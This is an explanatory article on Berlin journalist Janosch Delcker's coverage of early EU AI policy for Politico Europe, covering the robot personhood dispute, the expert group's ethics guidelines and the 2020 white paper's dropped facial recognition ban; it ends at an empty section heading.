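# Janosch Delcker's reporting on early European AI policy

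## Who Janosch Delcker is and how Politico came to have an AI correspondent

Janosch Delcker is a Berlin journalist who covered artificial intelligence full-time for Politico Europe, a Brussels news organisation that reports on European Union politics, from January 2018 to the end of November 2020. When he started, the EU had no law on AI. The European Parliament had asked the year before whether the most advanced robots might need their own legal status, and nobody had settled who should pay when a robot causes damage. By the time he left, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had published a white paper with options for a law. The Commission proposed that law, the AI Act, on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) describes it as the world's first omnibus AI regulation, meaning a single law for AI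 in general rather than for one trade or product.

Delcker's years on the AI beat came before there was a legal text to report on. The material to cover was expert advice, drafts and consultations, much of which reached the public late or not at all.

The record of Delcker's career is thin but mostly consistent. It consists of his own biography, profiles posted by employers and event organisers, and short notices in Talking Biz News, an American trade site that follows job moves in business journalism. The evidence for what he reported comes from his own posts and pages, scholars and other writers who cite him, and the official documents he was writing about, rather than from the Politico articles themselves. It often shows that he covered a subject but not how he described it.

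### From literature to the Berlin office

Delcker came to AI from politics and, before that, from literature. His own biography lists three degrees, none in computing: a bachelor's in media and literature from Humboldt University in Berlin, a master's in literature from New York University and a master's in political journalism from Columbia University. He held a Fulbright scholarship and did the 18-month journalism fellowship at Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international public broadcaster. He also worked as a staff reporter for Spiegel Online, the website of the news weekly Der Spiegel, before he joined Politico, according to *Delcker to exit Politico* (Thompson, 2020), a notice for Talking Biz News.

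In 2015, Delcker won a national award from the US Foreign Press Association, moved from New York back to Berlin, his home town, and became Politico's staff correspondent for German and European politics there, according to an older contributor profile, The Intercept's *Janosch Delcker*. The American company Politico and the German publisher Axel Springer had formed a joint venture in 2014 to start Politico Europe, which published its first print issue on 23 April 2015.

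A week before that issue, Roush (2015), in *Politico Europe hires economy, tech and media reporters*, listed some of the founding staff. Matthew Karnitschnig came from the Wall Street Journal to run the Berlin office. David Meyer in Berlin and Zoya Sheftalovich in Brussels would cover European technology, and Nick Hirst would cover competition policy and help with technology regulation. Delcker is not on the list, and the month he started is unclear. Thompson wrote that Delcker had spent "nearly six years" at the organisation when he left in November 2020, so he would have joined about as early as the European edition could have hired anyone.

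In his first job there, he covered German national politics, parliament and security policy. By his own account, he began writing about AI in the mid-2010s, when most people still regarded it as "blue sky research" and technology reporting was something of a niche. His early AI stories therefore probably ran alongside his political ones.

### Why a political newsroom wanted one

Politico Europe had technology reporters from its first week. What changed in January 2018 was that one reporter got one technology and nothing else.

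None of the notices or biographies records the editors' reasons, but the business model suggests one. Politico Europe has a free website and also sells Politico Pro, a subscription service it started in 2015 for organisations that need to track policy as it develops. Subscribers get daily newsletters, news alerts and longer analysis, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership*, a profile of the company. By 2018 a subscription cost at least 7,000 euros a year, and subscriptions brought in nearly half of Politico Europe's revenue. A company that pays that much wants to hear about a rule while there is still time to influence or prepare for it. AI suited such customers well in early 2018 because governments had begun to talk about rules, few people knew what the rules might be, and almost any large firm could be affected.

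Politico went on to build more around the subject. In March 2019 it ran a special issue, *The AI Issue*, illustrated by Nicolás Ortega. The text accompanying his drawings (Ortega, 2019) is about the EU's hope that "trustworthy" AI would make up for the lead of American and Chinese companies. On 15 October 2020, six weeks before Delcker left, Politico held an online AI summit with a separate EU programme, a "global presenting sponsor" and several smaller sponsors. By then Politico could use the subject to sell advertising and events as well as subscriptions, though the sponsorship is not evidence about anyone's reporting.

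### Was he the first?

Delcker describes Politico as "the first major publication in the world" to appoint him as its full-time AI correspondent. He is evidently claiming to have been the first full-time AI correspondent at a major publication.

Event organisers have since broadened the claim. re:publica's *Janosch Delcker*, a speaker page for a Berlin digital conference, states that Politico "named him the world's first AI correspondent" in 2018. Reeperbahn Festival's *Janosch Delcker*, a speaker page for a Hamburg event, contains the same sentence word for word. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so the two identical texts count as one source. Both pages also drop the words "major" and "full-time", which matter because plenty of reporters wrote about AI before 2018. The narrower claim, about a job title at a large outlet, is much easier to believe.

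Delcker held one of the earliest posts of this kind and says it was the first, but no independent evidence confirms or refutes his claim. Thompson, who wrote for a site that tracks such appointments, called him "Politico's European artificial intelligence correspondent" but did not say he was the first.

### When he left

Delcker's departure from Politico is easier to date, and the date matters for anyone who wants to connect him with the AI Act. Thompson wrote in a notice of 18 November 2020 that Delcker was leaving at the end of that month. Delcker had not announced his next job, but wrote on Twitter that he was staying in journalism "and on the tech beat". According to his own biography, he became DW's chief technology correspondent in February 2021.

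Shorter profiles don't make clear when Delcker left Politico. DW's *Janosch Delcker*, for example, lists his work for Politico and Der Spiegel "before joining DW in 2021", which could easily suggest that he was still at Politico when that year began. He had already left, about two months before he started at DW. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, he had been at DW for about ten weeks, and other people wrote Politico's coverage of the proposal.

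### AI: Decoded

At Politico Delcker also wrote AI: Decoded, a newsletter on AI policy. Much less is on record about it than its reputation would suggest.

Melissa Heikkilä took over Politico's AI coverage after Delcker and would be "anchoring the weekly AI: Decoded newsletter", Talking Biz News reported. She had been a technology reporter at Politico, covering subjects from digital tax and the gig economy to consumer policy and data, and had previously worked at The Economist. She was based in London, with regular trips to Brussels "depending upon the pandemic situation". The notice is undated, but that remark fits the months after Delcker's departure. The newsletter was weekly when she took it on, but it is unknown whether Delcker had published it weekly from the start.

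The launch date of AI: Decoded is also missing. The best clue is from 24 October 2019, when Peter Bihr, a Berlin consultant on technology and society, praised Delcker's reporting in his own newsletter, *S06E09 of Connection Problem* (Bihr, 2019). He also highly recommended "their newsletter" but did not name it. He may have meant AI: Decoded, in which case it existed by that autumn, or one of Politico's broader technology newsletters. If Delcker was writing AI: Decoded as AI correspondent, it began between January 2018 and November 2020, but the public record does not support a more precise date with any confidence.

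It is also unclear who could read the newsletter. Politico restricted many of its newsletters on single policy areas to Pro subscribers. Bihr did not mention a paywall when recommending the unnamed newsletter to a general audience, which weakly suggests that anyone could sign up for that one. Neither the biographies nor the trade notices describe what a typical issue contained.

Heikkilä had stopped writing for Politico by May 2022, when she joined MIT Technology Review. She later became AI correspondent of the Financial Times, according to Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkila as AI correspondent*. The title was new when Delcker received it, but by the time Heikkilä took the Financial Times job it was an ordinary one at a large newspaper. Politico now has a "Technology & AI" newsletter, and the reporter Jasper Bennink writes for it, according to his speaker profile, WeAreDevelopers'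 *Jasper Bennink*. It is unclear whether the newsletter grew out of AI: Decoded.

### How an EU rule comes about

An AI correspondent in Europe was following a lawmaking process that begins with the Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws. Before proposing a law on a new subject, the Commission often collects advice, and in 2018 it appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. It may then publish a white paper, which sets out policy options, and invite comments from anyone. After the AI white paper of 2020, for instance, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a Canadian non-profit, held two workshops within eight days and sent the Commission a report based on its staff's analysis and participants' contributions.

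Next the Commission publishes a proposal, which is a complete legal text. It goes to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and to the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. Both can amend the proposal and both must agree to it; *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a study of the AI Act, describes them as on an equal footing. Closed negotiations called trilogues take place alongside the formal votes. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes these as "informal back-room compromise". The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force.

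Guidelines and laws are easy to confuse in news coverage. The ethics guidelines that the expert group published in April 2019 told companies what trustworthy AI should look like, but they were not legally binding, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring them. The AI Act is a regulation, the type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. Under the Commission's proposal, national market surveillance authorities, which already police product safety, would enforce it. For AI that poses minimal risk, the proposal only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

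### Reporting on texts that nobody has published

Once the Commission has published a proposal, any lawyer or lobbyist can read it and any general reporter can summarise it, but the earlier stages are harder to follow. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace the first public sign of a law like the AI Act to "a cryptic few sentences" in a Commission paper for a meeting of EU leaders in Sibiu, Romania, in May 2019. Somebody who did not already follow the subject would have missed them. Drafts also change before publication, and someone who reads only the final version can't tell what was removed. A leaked version of the white paper, for example, contained a moratorium on facial recognition that was not in the published version.

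Bihr's October 2019 newsletter gives an example of this kind of reporting. The German government's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, was about to publish recommendations on algorithms. Delcker had seen a draft and written about it for Politico. Bihr, who had not read the recommendations, passed Delcker's summary on to his readers.

By that summer, the German experts wanted to sort AI systems into five levels of risk. Systems on levels three and four would have to meet strict transparency requirements, and those on level five would be banned. High-risk applications would carry a visible label. The experts also wanted lawmakers to permanently drop the idea of giving some AI systems legal personality. They called for common rules in European law that would bind public bodies and private companies in every sector, so their report concerned the EU as well as Germany. A year and a half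 later, the Commission also proposed sorting AI by risk and banning some practices at the highest risk level.

Delcker read the draft's call for common European rules as directly at odds with the EU's own expert group, which had advised that "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation should be avoided". Bihr was not sure the two clashed, and his doubt was reasonable, because a rule can cover every sector and still leave most of the detail open. But the draft also included compulsory labels, transparency duties and an outright ban, which are fairly prescriptive and support Delcker's reading better than the call for common rules does. Bihr wrote that he leaned towards trusting Delcker's interpretation, since Delcker had read the document and he had not, and since the reporting on the subject so far had been "really good".

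Like Delcker, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung covered the recommendations. Delcker also wrote about companies. In the same issue, Bihr credited him with showing how much AI research Amazon did in Germany, in an article prompted by the move of Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, to the Berlin retailer Zalando. Bihr, who worked in the field and was interviewing people about European AI policy at the time, called Amazon's presence "a massive blind spot" for him.

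## 2018 and 2019: robot liability, ethics guidelines and the race with the United States and China

Delcker had been Politico's AI correspondent for about three months when the site published "Europe divided over robot 'personhood'" on 11 April 2018. The division was over electronic personality, a legal status for robots that the European Parliament had raised in February 2017. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a study of what AI researchers and the public believe, cites the article under Delcker's name.

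### Who pays when a robot causes damage

The European Parliament was concerned about liability because a machine that keeps learning after its sale may cause damage that neither its maker nor its owner chose, and the victim may struggle to find anyone to sue. In its resolution on robotics, Parliament described two ways to handle this (European Parliament, 2017). Under strict liability, a victim would only have to prove the damage and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Under a "risk management" approach, whoever could minimise the risk would be liable, even if they had not been careless. Parliament added that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

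The Commission was to study a list of options before it proposed a law. Most were financial: compulsory insurance of the kind car owners buy, a compensation fund for damage that no policy covered, and limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into such a fund. The last option was electronic personality, which would make the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", into "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

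Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg Social Democrat who wrote the report behind the resolution, compared electronic personhood to the legal personality of a company in a 2018 Leaders League interview, *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)*. If a robot acted so autonomously that no human was liable for an accident, the electronic person would be the vehicle for a fund to compensate the victim.

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, organised the opposition. While the Commission was drafting its first AI strategy, her *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (Nevejans, 2018) warned that the strategy might include legal personality for robots. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April and gives 156 signatories. The letter stayed open for signature, and 257 people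 had signed by 8 June.

The signatories thought Parliament had overestimated robots. They wrote that its view was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements" (quoted in Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). They rejected the claim that humans cannot be held liable for what autonomous machines do. They also objected that if the law modelled a robot's personality on that of a natural person, the robot might acquire rights, which they held would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. One signatory explained this legal objection in *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), a post for a Utrecht University research group.

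The Utrecht signatory, who had attended a seminar on the letter, also raised a problem with Parliament's definition of autonomy. Parliament had defined it as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence", but somebody has to build every robot. Two speakers at the seminar argued that it was still possible to trace the human involvement. Another doubted that the EU had the power to create such a legal person.

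Delvaux herself reported the most practical objection. Consumer associations and experts had told her that companies might no longer be held responsible for their products and might take bigger risks. An electronic person can pay out only what somebody has paid into its fund, so a victim whose losses exceeded the fund would be worse off than one who could sue the manufacturer.

Delvaux replied to the letter on 13 April. According to Hansens, in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said the experts had read only part of her report, which did not call for a new legal status and only asked the Commission to study one. She preferred the risk management approach. She was right about the text, though Nevejans had described the resolution as "proposing the adoption" of legal personality and some press reports went further. But the signatories wanted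 the Commission to drop the option, and Delvaux gave little reason to keep it, since she preferred another.

Since then, the sceptics have largely won. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) contrasts the 2017 resolution with later reports, directives and declarations that warn against treating AI as if it were human. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that most legal systems could give AI legal personality but should not do so for now, because it would obscure who is accountable.

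### Nemitz on what ethics cannot do

On 30 October 2018 Delcker posted a thread recommending a new paper by Paul Nemitz, an official in the Commission's justice department. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Nemitz (2018) asked which of the problems AI creates can "safely and with good conscience" be left to ethics and which need enforceable law.

He takes his test from constitutional law. Under what he calls the principle of essentiality, a parliament must legislate on any matter that concerns people's fundamental rights or is important to the state. Ethics can guide what companies and their staff do beyond their legal duties, but it can't replace those duties. AI will be used in schools, health care, policing and elections, so by this test much of it requires legislation.

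Nemitz also thought caution was needed because a handful of companies already had the money, the personal data and the platforms on which people discuss politics, and were also developing AI. The early internet had at least come from academics and idealists. He found it "astonishing" that people who wanted a law on AI were on the defensive, given that architects follow building codes, cars need approval before they go on the road, and compulsory seat belts, which industry fought, had halved traffic deaths.

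In the sharpest passage, Nemitz wrote that corporations had made "a move of genius" by starting to finance work on AI ethics, which made them look well-intentioned while it delayed work on legislation. He granted that many of their employees meant well and had something to contribute, and he asked everyone in the debate to disclose any funding or employment that might bias them. The charge is plausible, but he supports it mostly with the companies' earlier record of resisting regulation. He doesn't identify a bill that an ethics programme delayed, and there were almost no AI bills in 2018.

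Nemitz called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the first piece of legislation for AI. He argued that opponents of an AI law were repeating what lobbyists had said against data protection before 1995 and again between 2012 and 2016. One complaint was that law moves too slowly for technology. Nemitz answered that a law can stay relevant by not naming particular technologies. If AI learns to recognise people from behind by their body shape, for instance, body shape becomes personal data and the GDPR covers it without an amendment.

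Another complaint was that legal texts are too vague for engineers. The GDPR's negotiators faced nearly 4,000 requests for amendments, and Nemitz regarded the resulting compromises as a normal product of democracy that judges can interpret later. He noted that lobbyists had attacked drafts of the GDPR both for giving too little legal certainty and for being too prescriptive. The GDPR's passage shows that legislators can overcome such objections. The same approach may not suit AI, because a privacy law mainly covers personal data, while an AI law has to cover everything from toys to medical devices.

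Delcker thought readers should know Nemitz's arguments, which does not mean he agreed with them. A reporter on the subject had reason to flag a Commission official who wanted binding rules while the Commission's own experts were writing voluntary ones. Nemitz was also one of the 16 members of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, whose draft recommendations Delcker reported on a year later.

### How 52 people wrote the ethics guidelines

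The Commission announced its AI strategy on 25 April 2018 and set up the High-Level Expert Group (HLEG) in June. The best inside account is *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission. According to Smuha, the members came from 28 countries and included academics, company representatives, trade unionists and consumer advocates. They had six months to produce a first draft and three more to revise it, while also preparing a second report on policy and investment. They met nine times before adopting the guidelines.

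The group worked by consensus, so no bloc could outvote the others. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. None did, though the first page of the guidelines says that members don't necessarily agree with every statement in them.

The need for consensus also kept a "CERN for AI" out of the group's 2019 reports. Philipp Slusallek, a member, repeatedly proposed this central European research facility, named after the physics laboratory in Geneva. Some colleagues expected politicians never to agree on a site and others saw no need for a central one, according to interviews in *We Need a CERN for AI*.

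The final guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derive seven requirements from them:

1. **Human agency and oversight:** people can supervise the system, and it respects their fundamental rights.
2. **Technical robustness and safety:** it is accurate and reliable, resists attack and has a fallback plan.
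3. **Privacy and data governance:** it protects personal data, and its developers control the quality of data and access to it.
4. **Transparency:** others can trace and explain its decisions.
5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to different users.
6. **Societal and environmental wellbeing:** developers consider its effects on society, democracy and the environment.
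7. **Accountability:** auditors can examine it, and people it harms can get redress.

The last chapter turns each requirement into questions for developers. The group had wanted to test these on real systems before publication but ran out of time. It piloted them afterwards and presented a final checklist in July 2020, when its mandate ended, according to the European Commission.

The members published their first draft on 18 December 2018, and more than 500 people commented over the next six weeks. Many complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law, and some suspected "ethics washing", the use of voluntary principles to head off binding rules. A small legal task force reviewed the text in response. The draft had divided trustworthy AI into two components, one combining fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles and the other covering technical robustness. The final version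 made "lawful" a separate component and stated that the guidelines were not meant to replace or deter regulation.

Commenters had also asked what to do when two principles conflict. The group added a section on trade-offs, under which some rights, such as human dignity, can't be balanced against anything else. If developers find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". The group also widened the scope from the draft's trustworthy AI "made in Europe" to AI used in Europe, wherever it came from.

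Members disagreed until the last hour of the last meeting about whether to list artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can, among the ethical risks. Smuha notes that members often didn't take sides by interest group, so the dispute was not simply industry against everyone else.

### Metzinger and the missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and a member of the group, attacked the result within days in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. He called it "a compromise of which I am not proud" and, in the same sentence, the best in the world on the subject. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reproduces extracts from his article in English. Summaries of the article tend to report only half of that judgement, although *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a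 comparison of policies around the world, reports both.

He thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. If a company was unethical, he argued, reliable AI would make it better at behaving unethically. He believed the phrase served to develop future markets and make an investment strategy look better. He also found the text deliberately vague and complained that it ignored long-term risks.

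Metzinger most regretted the lack of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe would rule out altogether. The published guidelines instead list "critical concerns", including covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons. Developers should consider these uses carefully but do not have to avoid them. The passage on trade-offs comes closest to a prohibition, but developers decide when it applies. Metzinger concluded that only the next Commission could realistically draw convincing lines.

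Smuha argues that critics who wanted law were complaining to the wrong people, because the Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines and an expert group has no power to make law. She adds that the guidelines were only half of the group's work. In June 2019 the same experts published policy recommendations that called for the Commission to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns" and to consider compulsory traceability, audits and advance oversight for AI that could significantly affect people's lives.

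She responds to the conceptual objection about the trustworthiness of machines by saying that the revised text explicitly covers the people and organisations around a system as well as the software. This answers that objection but does not address the problem of an untrustworthy company.

Smuha was defending her own project, but the June recommendations count against the charge that ethics was a substitute for law. So does the Commission's later statement that the seven requirements were guiding its legislation. Metzinger's complaint about vagueness is more convincing. Agence Europe's *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* quotes the guidelines as saying that how much a developer must explain "depends strongly on the context" and on how serious a wrong result would be. This is sensible advice, but two developers could interpret it very differently.

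### Could ethics be a competitive advantage?

The Commission had an economic motive as well as an ethical one, as it hoped customers would choose AI they could trust. When its vice-president Andrus Ansip presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019, he called ethical AI "a win-win proposition that can become a competitive advantage for Europe" (*EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence*, 2019).

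Politico had been writing about this hope for a year. TU Delft's notice *Virginia Dignum in Politico about AI Ethics* records the article "In global AI race, Europe pins hopes on ethics", published on 25 April 2018. Dignum, an AI researcher at the Dutch university, told Politico that transparency meant opening up algorithms and also disclosing which data companies used, how they collected them and where humans took part in a decision. Politico published "Europe's silver bullet in global AI battle: Ethics" in March 2019. Delcker's authorship of the two articles is unconfirmed because neither TU Delft's notice nor the one about the March article names a reporter, though he is the most likely author.

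The notice about the March article comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. According to ITIF's *Europe's Silver Bullet in Global AI battle* (2019), its own Daniel Castro, the critic in the article, called the EU's approach "naive" and compared AI to a motor race in which the more ethical driver still loses if the car is slower. He expanded on this in an August opinion article for Euronews, *Europe will be left behind if it focuses on ethics* (2019). He wrote that there is no universal agreement on what is ethical, and that European policymakers were less interested in settling that than in the advantage they expected from it.

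Describing AI development as a race emphasizes speed, but buyers of medical software or cars also care about safety, which they often can't check for themselves. A credible standard could help them. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) suggests that the EU could lead in measuring and certifying AI, given its record with vehicle emission standards and product certification. The survey also mentions the risks of reduced competitiveness and "ethics shopping".

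The HLEG's revision made the Commission's case harder to make, though. Once the guidelines applied to all AI used in Europe, an American company that met them would be just as trustworthy as a German one. European companies would gain only if they could comply sooner or more cheaply, which might be hard because large foreign competitors can afford plenty of lawyers.

By 2025 the EU had shifted its emphasis from regulation towards innovation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The think tank argued that Europe could keep its regulatory model credible only with targeted support for its own AI companies and investment in infrastructure. This supports part of Castro's objection, since ethics did not close the gap by itself.

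Europe was behind in April 2019, when it had no AI law, so the gap doesn't show that rules caused it. Farrell (2025), in *Can the EU's Dual Strategy of Regulation and Investment Redefine AI Leadership?*, argued that looser rules for the large providers of general-purpose AI would mainly deepen Europe's dependence on American technology. Farrell still saw trustworthy AI as a possible European strength, provided investment came with it, which is a more modest claim than Ansip's and easier to defend.

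### Germany's strategy and autonomous weapons

Germany adopted the same idea in its national AI strategy of November 2018, which presents ethical and legal requirements as the future "trademark" of AI made in Germany. The strategy was domestic news for Delcker, a correspondent in Berlin, but no citable source credits him with a particular article on it. *Machine Politics* (Franke and Sartori 2019), a study for the European Council on Foreign Relations, links to a Politico article on Germany's lag behind China but does not name its author.

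Three ministries led the work on the 47-page German strategy. Franke and Sartori found it cautious and mainly concerned with protecting German industry, especially small and medium-sized manufacturers. It promised at least 100 additional professorships and mentioned cooperation with France more than with any other country. The French strategy, written by a team under the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, treated AI as a matter of geopolitical power and made defence one of its four priority sectors. The German strategy had one sentence on defence, which left the subject to the defence ministry.

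Delcker's coverage of the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons is no better documented. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Campaigners wanted a ban, arguing that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a human life. France refused to support one because it did not want to rule out advanced capabilities, and it and Germany proposed a political declaration as a compromise.

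Franke and Sartori thought European governments were discussing arms control in public while having a separate conversation with their defence industries. Britain's Taranis, an experimental armed drone, could apparently already take off, land and identify targets without human intervention.

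## 2020 and 2021: from the white paper to the AI Act proposal

Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, announced in July 2019 that she would regulate AI within 100 days of taking office. On 19 February 2020, the Commission presented a white paper instead of a law. In *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, Kayser-Bril counted this as von der Leyen's 80th day in office. Journalists had been reading drafts for a month, and the final text no longer included the idea that had attracted the most attention.

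### The ban that disappeared

Euractiv, a Brussels news site, obtained a draft of the white paper and reported on 17 January 2020 that the Commission was considering a temporary ban on the use of facial recognition by public bodies and private companies. *Commission considers facial recognition ban in AI 'white paper'* (Stolton, 2020) listed the draft's five options: voluntary labels, special requirements for public administrations and facial recognition, binding requirements for high-risk AI, changes to safety and liability law, and new governance arrangements. Bloomberg reported on a draft the same day. *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition* (Drozdiak, 2020) began with the binding requirements, which were to cover "high-risk sectors" such as healthcare and transport.

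In its December draft, the Commission considered banning facial recognition for three to five years but suggested that this might not be the best option, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. The Brussels news agency had read a newer version, dated 21 January, which contained no moratorium and no special duties for public administrations. The Commission had also added that the rules should not be "overly prescriptive", to spare small companies paperwork. The week before the white paper was published, Science|Business' *European Commission white paper will consider mandatory testing for 'high-risk' AI* also reported that the latest leaked draft no longer contained the moratorium.

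Mayer Brown's *EU Commission Publishes Its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a law firm's summary, links the change to objections that unnamed "various stakeholders" raised after the leak. Those objections would have had to take effect within four days, the time between Euractiv's story and the draft without the ban. The Commission's own doubts in December may have mattered just as much.

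In the final text, the Commission replaced the ban with a promise of a "broad European debate" on when, if ever, remote biometric identification in public places might be justified. It defined remote biometric identification as identifying many people at a distance by continuously checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. The definition excluded airport gates that compare one traveller with one passport. The Commission pointed out that EU data protection law already prohibited the use of biometric data to identify people, with exceptions such as a substantial public interest set out in law. A moratorium would also have suspended uses that fell within those exceptions.

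Campaigners were unimpressed. Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, did not want the EU to allow mass surveillance "without fully understanding" its effects on people, according to a EUobserver article quoted in Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*.

### When AI would count as high-risk

The European Commission wanted new binding requirements only for high-risk AI. To count as high-risk, a system had to meet both parts of the Commission's test.

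1. **A risky sector.** The law would contain a complete list of sectors in which significant risks were likely. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and the courts. It would review the list periodically.
2. **A risky use.** The way somebody used the system within that sector also had to make significant risks likely. Examples were uses that could injure or kill people, affect their legal rights, or have effects they could not reasonably avoid.

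The Commission illustrated the test with software that schedules hospital appointments. Healthcare would probably be on the list, so the software meets the first part. A flaw could make a patient turn up at the wrong time or have to book again, but the Commission thought this would "normally" not be serious enough to justify legislation. The software therefore fails the second part and is exempt from the new requirements, although existing law, including the GDPR, still applies. A program that calculated drug doses in the same hospital would probably meet both parts, since a mistake could injure someone.

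The word "normally" matters here because if the booking software also decides which patients are urgent, an error could delay treatment for a serious illness. The Scottish Government's consultation response, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, used medical booking as an example of a risky application whose danger depends on context. The Scottish Government doubted that any universal set of criteria could divide AI neatly into high-risk and low-risk.

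The Commission allowed exceptions to the two-part test. It would treat some uses of AI as high-risk in any sector: recruitment, decisions affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. Facial recognition in public thus moved from a possible ban in December to the strictest category of permitted AI in February.

Developers of high-risk AI would have to train it on sufficiently broad and representative data, keep records of how they built it, explain its limits to users, and make sure it was accurate and robust. Human oversight could take different forms. For example, only a person might be allowed to reject a social security claim, software might be allowed to reject a credit card application if a person could review the decision afterwards, and a driverless car might need a stop button.

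The most demanding part was a check before the product went on sale. It could include testing, inspection or certification, and examiners might look at the algorithm and the training data. If the data was inadequate, the developer might have to retrain the system in the EU. American and Chinese companies would face the same checks if they sold AI in Europe. Developers of lower-risk AI could choose to use a quality label, but would then have to meet its requirements.

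*An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* (2020), from the Irish think tank IIEA, identified a gap in this scheme. The Commission had proposed no way of judging AI used in situations where harm to somebody may be unavoidable, such as emergency medicine or a car about to crash. Hospitals and carmakers might therefore be slow to adopt systems that were safer than people.

### How Delcker and others read the plan

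On the day of publication, Delcker opened a thread by describing the plan as tough on high-risk AI and a blow to industry lobbying. This was a reasonable reading compared with what the EU had before. Ten months earlier, the EU's main achievement on AI had been a set of voluntary ethics guidelines, and Nemitz had accused companies of using ethics to delay legislation. The Commission was now proposing legal duties and compulsory checks.

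But not all the companies were lobbying against a law. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, visited Brussels in January 2020 and wrote in the Financial Times that there was "no question in my mind" that AI needed regulation, according to Tech Brew (2020). John Giannandrea, Apple's head of AI, had also visited. Such companies cared more about what the rules would contain than about whether there would be any.

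Industry had reason to be fairly pleased with the content. Most AI would face no new requirements, and the Commission had dropped the moratorium. It also promised not to be "excessively prescriptive", close to its expert group's wording in 2019. Frederike Kaltheuner, a technology policy fellow at Mozilla, told MIT Technology Review that the plan would not apply to advertising technology. Google and Facebook, two of the largest companies lobbying in Brussels, earn most of their money from advertising, so the plan would not have covered their main business.

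AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, thought the Commission had barely regulated at all. Kayser-Bril, its head of journalism, called the definition of high-risk AI "slightly tautological" because it amounted to significant risks in sectors where one expects significant risks. This criticism applies more to the wording than to the plan, which included a fixed list of sectors that would have settled half of the definition. He objected more broadly that the Commission saw regulation as a way to make consumers trust AI and buy more of it. He found no sign that it had seriously considered prohibiting anything, and noted that it treated AI's benefits as real but its risks as merely "potential".

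The most detailed criticism came from inside the EU, in an opinion published on 29 June by the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2020), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. He called the Commission's concept of high risk "too narrow" and its approach "all or nothing". The GDPR gives anyone who processes personal data some duties, which grow with the risk, whereas the white paper would have added no new duties for a system just below the high-risk threshold. The EDPS wanted basic safeguards for all AI, and he wanted a risky sector to trigger an assessment instead of being a condition for regulation.

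He also thought the Commission had focused too much on harm to individuals. If police software keeps sending patrols to one neighbourhood, for example, the whole area may suffer even though no single resident can show discrimination. He recommended banning some uses from the outset and cited the German Data Ethics Commission, whose draft Delcker had covered the previous autumn. He supported a moratorium on automated recognition of faces, gait, voice, fingerprints and keystrokes in public spaces. He warned that once the cameras and databases were in place, the authorities could easily find other uses for them.

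The European Data Protection Supervisor thought the GDPR already dealt with many of the risks to people whose data AI systems process, and he wanted the Commission to show which gaps a new law would fill.

*Europe's Strategy for AI Regulation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, helps explain why the same document could look both strict and lax. The EU was alarmed by what AI might do but also feared becoming a pawn between the United States and China. The Commission responded by being strict about a small group of systems and leaving the rest alone. Delcker was right about the systems in that group, while AlgorithmWatch and the EDPS had the better case about everything outside it.

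Delcker also remarked on American pressure for light rules. In January 2020, the US government had issued a draft memo on AI regulation, which a legal blog on Mondaq compared with the white paper. In September 2026, the US government was still urging other countries to avoid Europe's approach, according to Axios (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Axios that the United States often dealt with very similar concerns through the courts.

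### From consultation to proposal

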